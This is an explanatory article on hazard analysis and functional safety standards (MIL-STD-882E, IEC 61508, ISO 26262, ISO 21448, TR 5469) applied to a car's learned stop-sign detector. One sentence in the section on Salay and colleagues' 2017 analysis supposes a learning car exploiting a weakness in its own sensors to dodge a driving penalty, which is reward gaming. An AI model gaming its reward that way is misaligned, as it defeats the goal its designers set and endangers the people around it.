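# Hazard analysis across the lifecycle of an AI system

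## Hazards, lifecycles and learned components

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering in which engineers search a design for ways it could hurt people or damage things, and decide what to do about each one. When a machine depends on electronics and software, this work belongs to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers anti-lock brakes, railway signals and the emergency stop on a factory press. Engineers record what they find in a table called the hazard log, which they start while the system is still an idea and revise until the system is scrapped.

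Many such systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A typical example is the stop-sign detector in an automated car. Engineers collect thousands of pictures and a training algorithm fits a model to them, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like from forty metres away in the rain. Hazard tables were developed for parts with a written specification, and they fit learned components only loosely, partly because of the vocabulary.

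### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm.

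Suppose an automated car approaches a junction with a stop sign. The hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping. This is a system hazard, meaning a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm. If a cyclist is crossing, the situation is hazardous. The hazardous event happens when the car passes the sign without stopping and enters the cyclist's path, and the harm is the cyclist's broken leg.

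Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Guide 51, the probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the junction, these are how often cyclists cross, how often the car fails to stop, and how often somebody can still brake or swerve. Only the car's failure to stop depends on the detector, and only in part, since a stored map may also trigger the stop.

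In this scheme, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that society currently accepts in a given context. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, when it means protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A hazard table includes only recognised hazards, so a long table can look complete while omitting hazards that nobody thought of.

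Even the word "risk" means different things in different fields. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, contrasts the Guide 51 meaning with a broader ISO definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A late delivery is a risk under the broader definition, but safety engineers would not count it as one.

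### Faults, errors and failures

Three more words describe how a system comes to misbehave. Their definitions for cars are in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the ISO 26262 series on functional safety:

- A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail.
- An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true or theoretically correct one.
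- A failure is the end, permanent or passing, of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

A cracked solder joint in the camera is a fault. It scrambles some rows of pixels, which is an error, and the camera then stops delivering usable pictures, which is a failure. The chain can continue upwards, because a subsystem in an error state may be a fault in the larger system.

Engineers also sort failures by origin. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a systematic failure as one that has a deterministic link to a certain cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. The ILO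 Encyclopaedia gives wear and tear as the typical origin of random failures, and mistakes in specification and design as the origin of systematic ones. A practical test is to replace the part with a new copy, which fixes a worn-out camera but not badly specified software, because the new copy contains the same mistake.

According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not rates of systematic failure, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to foresee. In the same thread, Morgan (2018) objected that the definition of random failure seemed incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that disturb a bit in memory.

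The mistakes of a learned component count as systematic rather than random. Once training ends, a typical detector gives the same output for the same picture, and every copy makes the same mistakes. The error rate that engineers measure on a set of pictures holds only for conditions like those in the pictures, although having a rate makes the mistakes look random. Brazendale (1995) described systematic faults as errors in specification and design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs and environmental conditions, which fits a detector that misses signs in fog.

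### The fogged stop sign

Suppose the car meets its stop sign on a foggy morning. The lens is clean, the processor executes every instruction correctly, and the model is the one the engineers released. But fog has washed out the contrast between the sign and the sky, and the training pictures included few signs that looked like this. The model's score for "stop sign" stays below the threshold at which the car reacts, so the path-planning software receives no report of a sign and the car drives on.

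*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, shows stop signs photographed in ordinary and harsh conditions. It predicts that a system trained on the ordinary pictures will have difficulty with the harsh ones, and gives several reasons for such errors. Pictures can be ambiguous, especially at a distance and in bad weather, and training data can have gaps. Statistical learning also tends to favour common cases, so a model makes more mistakes on rare ones.

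The vocabulary of faults fits this case poorly. The computed value was wrong, so there was an error, and ISO accepts that an error can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. But it is hard to identify an abnormal condition in the car that would count as a fault, and without a fault there is no failure under the 2018 definition. A note in the first edition, from 2011, listed incorrect specification as a source of failure, but the 2018 edition dropped the note. Calling a thin training set a fault would make the term too broad to be useful, because almost any limit on what a component can do would then be a fault.

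The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. The gap may be in the specification of the vehicle's behaviour, such as a missing requirement to handle fog, or in an electronic part of the system, such as a detector that misses a sign in fog despite that requirement.

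Fog is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the detector's insufficiency into unsafe behaviour. On a clear day the detector has the same weakness, but the car stops every time. Because the hazard requires both the insufficiency and the triggering condition, analysts have to examine the component's limits and the conditions it will meet on the road.

Excluding fog from the conditions the car is designed for may only move the insufficiency from the sign detector to the fog detector. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain, or ODD. The National Academies give the example of a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Such a car must notice when it is leaving its ODD, and if it uses a learned component to check for fog, that component will also make mistakes.

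### How engineers make a learned component

Published accounts divide the development of a learned component into different stages. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses four: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) uses five, starting with scoping and ending with monitoring and maintenance. The order of work is much the same in both, and for the stop-sign detector it has six phases.

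1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out from the requirements on the car what the detector must do and in which ODD.
2. **Data collection and labelling.** Teams gather road pictures and may create artificial ones for scenes that are rare or dangerous to film. People then draw a box around each sign and name what is in it. A missing box, a badly placed one or a wrong name can make the detector worse.
3. **Training.** Engineers choose a type of model and a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make that number small.
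4. **Testing.** The team runs the trained model on pictures it has not met before, to find out whether it generalises. If the error is too high, the work returns to training or to the data.
5. **Release.** Engineers combine the model with conventional software and hardware and put the result into cars.
6. **Monitoring.** The team follows the detector in use, collects new pictures and may retrain the model, which starts the sequence again.

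Development uses three sets of data. The algorithm fits the model to the training data, which here are pictures. Engineers hold back a second set, the validation data, from the fitting and consult it repeatedly during development, for instance to choose the training algorithm's settings. They keep the test data apart until the model is ready, because after many rounds of tuning a good score on the validation data partly reflects the tuning. Ashmore and colleagues call the test set "verification data". They want the team to produce it independently of the training data, and they allow cases chosen to check a particular point, so it could include a batch of fogged signs.

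The word "validation" can mislead readers who come from safety engineering. In software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, but in machine learning, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, it means a routine check that the developers run themselves to calibrate training. A good validation score is therefore no evidence that the system has been independently assessed.

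The National Academies treat an ML component's data as the specification of its correct functioning, a role that a document has in conventional engineering. They say this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. A reviewer can check a written specification line by line for omissions, but it is much harder to do that with a million pictures. In effect, whoever decides where to send the camera cars, and whoever draws the boxes, is writing part of the specification.

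### Why safety work follows the phases

One reason to organise safety work by phase is that the best remedies are available only early. Guide 51 ranks the ways to reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It bases this order on experience that design features are likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. A team that finds a hazard after release has mostly lost the chance to make the design itself safe.

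The other reason is a small body of evidence about when in the lifecycle the causes of incidents arise. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined 34 incidents involving control systems and sorted them by the phase in which the primary cause arose. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet first published in 1995, reports the results. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers, gives the breakdown, and the counts in the right-hand column are calculated from its percentages.

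| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for 59% of the failures, which fits the notice's statement that about three-fifths were already in place before operation began. Adding installation and commissioning brings the total to 65%. Another fifth came from later changes, which is a reason to keep the hazard log open after the system enters service.

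These numbers are weak evidence. One incident accounts for about three percentage points, so the order of the smaller categories could easily be due to chance. HSE compiled the booklet to raise awareness, using cases that showed how people could have prevented obvious defects, so the cases may not be typical. Each incident also counts under a single primary cause, although incidents often have several causes.

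The study also predates machine learning in control systems. The 2003 edition kept the 1995 incident analysis unchanged. HSE maintain that the findings still apply despite later advances in control technology, which seems reasonable for conventional systems. It is harder to justify applying them to learned components. If data act as a specification, the largest category in the table has a counterpart in data collection and labelling, and one would expect many problems to start there. This is an argument by analogy that the 34 incidents do not test.

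### System hazards and AI hazards

Writers on AI have adopted the phase-by-phase table, but many fill it with something other than hazards in the Guide 51 sense. Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality, and they compile a list of them. By this definition, wrong labels and a badly chosen loss function are AI hazards, whereas under Guide 51 the hazard would be the car that does not stop.

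Their own example shows how much the two meanings differ. Object detectors may recognise light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be training data that became biased during collection or preparation. It may also be the loss function or the measures the team used to judge performance. A single danger on the road thus has several possible "hazards" as its cause, arising in different phases.

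The looser usage is defensible because "potential source of harm" is a broad phrase, and wrong labels can lead to harm indirectly. Schnitzer and colleagues also describe AI hazards as potential sources of harm that AI systems instigate. But this usage makes risk hard to rate. Severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm all describe an encounter between a machine and people, so a wrong label has none of them by itself. Missing a stop sign is harmless in software that sorts holiday photographs but can kill someone in a car.

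A phase-by-phase table for the stop-sign detector might contain entries like these:

| Phase | AI hazard | Effect on the detector or the car |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The ODD does not mention fog | Nobody collects or tests fogged signs |
| Data collection and labelling | Labellers skip faint signs | The model learns to treat faint signs as background |
| Training | The loss function penalises false alarms more than missed signs | The model misses doubtful signs |
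| Testing | All test pictures come from clear days | The team releases the detector on a score that does not hold in fog |
| Release | The production camera has less contrast than the one used for the training pictures | Signs look fainter than in training |
| Monitoring | Nobody reviews missed signs | The weakness survives each update |

All six rows are causes that can contribute to the same system hazard, a car that enters a junction without stopping. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the car is, and nobody can rank the rows by severity without first tracing each one to what the car would do on the road. But a table that lists only system hazards, such as "car does not stop", does not show the people who label pictures what to correct.

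The tracing has to cover more than the parts with an official safety function. The IET describe a network of sensors that uses AI to recognise patterns and passes its output to a conventional safety system. The AI performs no safety function, but a failure in the network could affect the safety system that relies on it. AI elsewhere in a plant could also increase how often a safety system has to act, giving it more chances to respond wrongly.

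## How hazard tables work in functional safety standards

Functional safety engineers use three types of table that are easy to confuse. A hazard worksheet has one row for each hazard of a single system, and these rows and their history make up the hazard log. A checklist names hazards and causes that engineers have encountered in many systems, as a reminder for whoever is filling in a worksheet. A technique table lists development methods rather than hazards, with a grade for how strongly a standards committee recommends each method.

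| | Hazard worksheet | Checklist | Technique table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical row | "Car enters junction without stopping" | "Inadvertent activation" | "Fault detection: highly recommended at SIL 3" |
| Who writes it | Engineers on the project | A standards committee, a company or researchers | A standards committee |
| When it changes | Throughout the life of the system | When somebody learns of a new kind of hazard | With a new edition of the standard |

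Schnitzer and colleagues' list of AI hazards is a checklist, although lists like it often look like worksheets. A quick way to tell the two apart is to check whether a row could have an owner and a status. "Wrong labels" on a published list has neither. A team would add it to the worksheet, as a cause of the missed stop, after finding 300 foggy pictures in which nobody drew a box around the sign and assigning someone to correct them.

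A team can apply every method recommended in its standard's technique tables and still overlook a hazard, because most of the methods help engineers implement the specification correctly.

### How a row grows in MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882, the US military standard for system safety, has an unusually explicit sequence for filling in a worksheet. The current revision is E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), with a Change 1 that the standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates to 27 September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, link that change to a policy on civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow if the department approved it. The sequence is much older than revision E, as the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already had preliminary, subsystem and system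 hazard analyses.

| Analysis | What goes in | What the analysts add to the row | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard list | The concept; accident reports, hazard logs and lessons from similar systems | A short description of the hazard and its causes | A row without a rating |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | The list, the proposed design, accident data | A first risk rating and possible safety measures | Safety criteria for the specifications |
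| Subsystem hazard analysis | The detailed design of each part, including software | Ways the part can fail, and whether it meets its safety requirements | Hazards that the part's developers must deal with |
| System hazard analysis | The parts together, with their interfaces | Causes that involve several parts at once | Changes to the overall design |
| Operating and support hazard analysis | Procedures, tools, staffing and conditions of use | Hazards from use and maintenance, with the procedures to control them | Warnings and instructions for manuals and training |

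Only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The five analyses are optional tasks, and the customer has to name each one it wants in the contract. Two programmes can therefore both comply with revision E after doing very different amounts of analysis.

Suppose an army orders the automated car as a driverless shuttle for one of its bases. The contractor compiles the preliminary list soon after work on the concept begins. One row reads "shuttle enters junction without stopping", with the cause "detector misses stop sign".

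Analysts first rate the row during the preliminary analysis. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, which includes any death) to 4 (negligible). Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with F for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Hitting a cyclist could kill them, so the severity is 1. The analysts judge that such a collision is likely at some time in the shuttle's life, so the probability is C. The combined rating, 1C, counts as High risk. It stays in the row as a fixed baseline, beside a target rating for the finished design and a separate rating for each trial or deployment. The analysts also propose a measure: a stored map of stop signs that can trigger the stop when the detector does not.

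During the subsystem analysis, engineers find that the detector misses faint signs in fog. In the system analysis, they consider the detector and the map together. The map lacks any sign put up since the last survey, so the shuttle gets no signal to stop at a new sign in fog. Analysts who looked at only one part could easily miss this combination. In the operating and support analysis, the team decides who updates the map and how soon after roadworks, and puts that instruction in the maintenance manual.

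A hazard that could kill is rated High at probability levels A to C, Serious at D and Medium at E, so it cannot be rated below Medium unless the designers eliminate it. Training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as elimination. In the Department of Defense's example values, level D runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, so two hazards coded 1D can differ a thousandfold in probability. Each programme also chooses its own unit of exposure, such as miles driven or the life of one vehicle, and readers need to know the unit to interpret the probabilities.

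The department considers severity and probability insufficient for assessing software, because the failure probability of a single software function cannot be estimated from historical data. The contractor instead combines severity with how much control the software has. If a function could cause a death and nothing can intervene in time, it gets the highest criticality index. The contractor must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If any of this work is not done, the hazard log must list the software's contribution as High risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

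### Hazard analysis in the IEC 61508 lifecycle

IEC 61508, from which several industries have derived their own standards, also relies on rigour where rates are unavailable. The IET reproduces its sixteen-phase lifecycle in a diagram. Hazard and risk analysis is phase 3, after the concept and the definition of scope. In phase 4 engineers write the overall safety requirements, and in phase 5 they allocate them to safety functions and other protective measures. They specify and build the electronic safety system only in phases 9 and 10. Installation, validation, operation, modification and disposal come later, and a modification returns engineers to whichever earlier phase the change affects.

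In phase 3, the analysts study the machine and its ordinary controls without the safety function. The gap between the risk they find and the risk people will tolerate determines the safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose excess pressure would burst a tank once in ten years, and its owner will tolerate a burst once in 2,000 years. An electronic shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005, which puts it in SIL 2. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares the SIL to the weight of snow a roof must carry, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.

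| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure in | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The hourly rates apply to functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year. The last column is for functions that act less often, like the tank's shutdown system. A car in town meets stop signs every day, so an hourly rate would apply to the function that responds to them. These rates are tiny for one machine but add up across a fleet. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and a function in each car fails at the upper limit of SIL 3, the fleet will have a dangerous failure about every ten days.

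Reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, as Lundteigen points out, and the technique tables exist mainly to keep those faults out.

### Technique tables and their entry on AI

IEC 61508 has seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. Part 3 is about software. Its technique tables each cover one stage or activity, such as writing the requirements, designing the architecture or modifying the finished program. The columns are SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each cell contains one of four grades:

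- **HR (highly recommended).** A team that leaves the technique out should explain why and get the assessor's agreement.
- **R (recommended).** This is a weaker recommendation than HR.
- **A dash.** The committee makes no recommendation for or against.
- **NR (not recommended).** A team that uses the technique anyway should explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

Fault detection, for example, has a dash at SIL 1, R at SIL 2 and HR at SIL 3 and 4. The grades rise with the SIL because a more dangerous failure justifies more work.

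*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the entry on AI as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. The grades are correct, but the entry is narrower than the post makes it sound. In the 2010 edition, which is still in force, the row is called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It appears in the architecture table, near other ways for software to recover from faults, and Part 7 explains it in terms of programs that analyse and respond to hazards while the system runs. A detector that has learned to recognise signs from pictures is a different use of AI. An assessor might still apply the row to it, and the team would then have to justify using the detector, since "not recommended" does not mean prohibited.

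The table in the railway software standard has a broader row, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with a dash at the lowest integrity level. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, the working group plans to add examples of uses outside safety-critical areas and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition of IEC 61508. The draft of Part 3, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, grades techniques by "systematic capability", a measure of confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults for a given SIL. The drafts also divide AI software into three technology classes. In the draft of Part 1, also from BSI, the standard alone is enough to cover class I, but it covers class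 II only when combined with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### Two HARA rows for the stop sign

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. In the concept phase they carry out a HARA, a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they combine each misbehaviour of the car with a driving situation. They rate the resulting hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
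- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (one that occurs on almost every drive or takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- **Controllability** is C1 if at least 99% of the people involved could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Each scale also has a zero, and an event rated zero on any of them needs no ASIL, the car industry's counterpart to a SIL. Here are two rows for an automated car with no driver. The ratings are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

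| | Missed sign | Sign that is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Car does not stop at a stop sign | Car brakes hard although there is no stop sign |
| Driving situation | Junction in town at 50 km/h, with a cyclist crossing | Main road at 80 km/h, with another car close behind |
| Possible harm | Car hits the cyclist | The car behind runs into it |
| Severity | S3 | S2 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
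| Controllability | C3 | C2 |
| ASIL | D | B |
| Safety goal | The car shall not enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping first | The car shall not brake hard when nothing requires it |

For the missed sign, severity is S3 because a cyclist hit by a car at 50 km/h may die. Exposure is E4 because a car in town meets junctions with crossing traffic on almost every trip. Exposure depends only on the situation, so the detector's error rate does not affect it. Controllability is C3 because nobody in the car can brake and the cyclist, who has the right of way, has very little time to react.

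A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table in every cell. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The missed sign scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D. Since D requires the maximum on all three scales, lowering any one rating by one step gives ASIL C. An attentive driver who could brake in time in nine cases out of ten would lower controllability to C2. Quieter roads, where this happened only about once a month, would lower exposure to E3. A speed low enough for the cyclist to probably survive would lower severity to S2.

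The stored map would not lower the rating if its purpose is to catch the detector's mistakes, because analysts have to rate the function as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own. Engineers take the map into account later, when they divide the safety goal into requirements on the detector and the other parts.

Analysts can also lower a rating by describing the situation too narrowly. If they write a separate row for the same junction in fog, and fog takes up less than 1% of driving time, exposure falls to E2, the sum to 8 and the ASIL to B, even though the car and the cyclist are the same. ISO 26262 forbids a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL. A separate row for fog is especially tempting with this detector because fog is when it misses signs. The row for the missed sign doesn't specify why the car fails to stop, so analysts can use it for both a broken camera and fog.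 However, ISO 21448, the standard that deals with fog, has no ASILs.

In the braking row, a detector mistakes a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement for a real one. Controllability depends mainly on the driver behind, since the rating covers everyone involved, not only the people in the automated car. Most drivers would brake in time, which gives C2, and the sum is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. If the vehicle behind were a heavy lorry, the analysts might choose S3, which would raise the goal to ASIL C.

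The two safety goals conflict. If engineers lower the score threshold for reporting a sign, the detector misses fewer real signs but reports more false ones. The ASILs indicate which failure requires more rigorous development, but engineers cannot derive the right threshold from them.

An ASIL also differs from a risk level in MIL-STD-882. The shuttle's code 1C includes an estimate of how often the collision will happen, including collisions caused by the shuttle's own failures. In a HARA, analysts leave out the likelihood of such failures, and the ASIL then determines how much developers must do to make them rare. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) finds no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels, but suggests that military projects can use the safety measures and analyses in ISO 26262.

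### How a later finding reopens a row

Suppose the shuttle starts its trials with the map installed and a rating of 1D, or Serious. During a foggy week, the trial team records eleven signs that the detector missed, two of which were also absent from the map. The analysts move the probability back up to C, which makes the risk High again. Under the Department of Defense's rules, an official with authority over High risks must accept the new rating, and a representative of the users must agree. Otherwise, the contractor has to reduce the risk, for instance by keeping the shuttles off the road in fog. The team keeps the original baseline and records each change of rating in the row's history.

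One of the standard's optional tasks requires the contractor to check every engineering change, deficiency report and waiver request for its effect on hazards, and to review accidents in similar systems outside the project. Some organisations also schedule reviews. For example, U.S. Air Force rules at one test complex require a review of High-risk hazards every year as well as after modifications, so each of those rows is reviewed again even if nobody has reported anything.

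Engineers may have to reassess a HARA row even if the detector hasn't changed. A carmaker might first sell a car that requires a driver to supervise it, choose C2 on that basis and develop the function to ASIL C. If the company later removes the driver, controllability becomes C3 and the safety goal rises to ASIL D. Engineers then have to revisit the work they did to ASIL C. The equivalent step in IEC 61508 is an impact analysis, which the IET recommend for any modification or upgrade. The team uses it to determine how far back in the lifecycle to go.

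### What an assessor checks in the hazard log

Assessors spend much of their work on the log following single rows from end to end. They can do this because the fields that the Department of Defense requires for a full log link each hazard to its causes, the possible accident, the measures against it, the method of verifying those measures and the person responsible. For each measure, the assessor looks for a requirement in the specification and a test or analysis that confirms the measure works, since a plan to run a test is not enough to close a row.

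The log also has to identify the hardware design or software release each row applies to, because a test of last year's release may prove little about this year's. For a learned component, it makes sense to record the trained model and the training data as well, since retraining can change the detector's behaviour while the surrounding program stays the same.

The assessor also checks who accepted the remaining risk, whether that person had the authority, and whether they signed before the first trial with people on the road. The history should explain every change of rating. If a risk fell from High to Medium without a new measure or new evidence, somebody may have adjusted the rating to meet a deadline. The National Academies include a record of all changes, even those made during maintenance, in the last step of a functional safety assessment. A potentially fatal hazard whose only measure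 is training or a notice is another warning sign, and the department advises against this.

Missing rows are harder to find. An assessor can compare the log with checklists and with accident reports from similar systems, and ask who took part in the analysis. The IET suggests including a data scientist, who may know of failure modes that the other participants don't.

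## Which parts of the standards carry over to machine learning

The software techniques in ISO 26262, the car standard, and IEC 61508 assume that people write the program. Some work equally well on a trained model, while others do not apply. Three documents examine which techniques carry over. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) sorts the car standard's techniques. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), compares IEC 61508 with AI for industry in general. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the car standards.

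### The 2017 comparison with ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, for places where a learned component needs different treatment from other software. They found such places in the hazard analysis and in software development. The software part had 75 techniques, 34 for individual units of code and the rest for the architecture that connects the units. They sorted only the 34 unit techniques because they assumed that carmakers would use machine learning only inside units.

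Most techniques that carry over unchanged treat the component as a black box. Boundary value analysis, for example, tests inputs at the edges of the permitted range, whatever the component contains. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break links in a neural network or change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A code walk-through needs adapting because reviewers cannot read a network line by line. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a model.

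About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply to a model at all, and the share was about the same among the recommended ones. A larger share of the highly recommended techniques worked unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs. That is little help with the missed stop sign, because its safety goal is rated ASIL D.

Salay and colleagues judged whether engineers can apply each technique, but did not test how many mistakes it finds. Boundary value analysis, for example, may find far fewer mistakes when the input is an image than when it is a reading from a speed sensor, because the sensor's permitted range has two numerical limits, while nobody can say where the boundary lies between pictures of a stop sign and pictures of something else.

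They also considered the standard's definition of a hazard too narrow, because it requires malfunctioning behaviour. A driver may stop watching the road because the steering assistance seems more capable than it is, or gradually lose the skill to take over, even when the car works as its designers intended. They were less worried about strange behaviour by the learned component itself. A car that learns by trial and error might exploit a weakness in its own sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to others. But they traced such behaviour to a fault in the reward, the score that the car learns to maximise, and the existing hazard analysis covers faults.

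They similarly concluded that the existing failure analysis could stay, although engineers would need new tools to find the faults. Machine learning has its own faults, such as a flawed training set, learning algorithm or network layout, but they all lead to a wrong output for some input, as most software faults do. This is true at a very general level, but analysts still have to work out which wrong outputs matter. For example, missing a sign and detecting one that wasn't there produced different HARA rows with different ASILs.

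Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require partial rules instead of a complete specification for tasks such as recognising pedestrians. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, software can discard any taller detection. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera pictures directly into steering commands. These systems have no separate stop-sign detector to analyse, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange whatever functions have formed inside the network.

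Later standards contain much of what they asked for, though the committees may have arrived at the same ideas independently:

| Recommendation in 2017 | Later standards |
|---|---|
| Count harm without a malfunction as a hazard | ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse; ISO 26262 kept its narrower definition in 2018 |
| Look for faults specific to machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 has fault models for AI; TR 5469 suggests them for the data, the model and the learning process |
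| Specify training sets and measure their coverage | ISO/PAS 8800 has a lifecycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance |
| Discourage end-to-end systems | No equivalent in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which is open to any AI method and vehicle function |
| Require the purpose of a technique instead of its details | TR 5469 reinterprets some techniques this way, such as limits on module size |

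### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its best-known idea is a classification of AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can cover it. For Class I, the existing standards are enough. For Class II, they leave gaps, but developers can identify additional methods to fill them. For Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

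One component can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries that run the stop-sign detector are Class I because reviewers can check them like other code, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. Some models are also Class I, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand.

The other half of the classification is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

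| Level | Use of AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The stop-sign detector |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that checks the camera for a dirty lens |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes part of the braking software |
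| B2 | Only during development, for a function without automatic decisions | A tool that helps design a warning light |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that chooses busier roads, so the emergency brake acts more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A music recommender |

Class I components at any level, and components of any class at level D, need only the existing standards. At levels A1 to C, a Class II component also needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which its developers have to establish. A Class III component has no accepted route to approval at those levels. A model that keeps learning after release is possible only at level D, which rules out a stop-sign detector that retrains itself on the road.

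The committee presents this table as an example, and it gives developers less guidance than it appears to. The Class II entry is the same from A1 to C, so it does not show how much less work the dirty-lens monitor needs than the detector. The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether suitable methods exist, and two teams could easily disagree about that. The boundary can also move as research advances, even if the model stays the same.

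TR 5469 has two worked examples, a car's camera perception and a warehouse robot's protective stop, and puts both in Class II at level A1. The car example lists seven properties the network should have, including generalisation to new pictures and resistance to small disturbances. But the analysis covers only one of them, "specifiability", and only for the training stage. It proposes using pictures from various road types and weather conditions, with two people labelling each picture and a third labelling a random 10%. These are sensible rules for data, but Class II also depends on finding methods for the other six properties, and a team that wants to put its stop-sign detector in that class would have to find most of those methods itself.

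### From desirable properties to acceptance criteria

When developers cannot show compliance with existing standards directly, they can use what TR 5469 calls the three-stage realization principle. The stages are data acquisition, "knowledge induction" (training, with help from human knowledge), and the processing that produces outputs. TR 5469 stresses that these stages are not a lifecycle. They do not include scoping or disposal, and their purpose is to draw attention to data.

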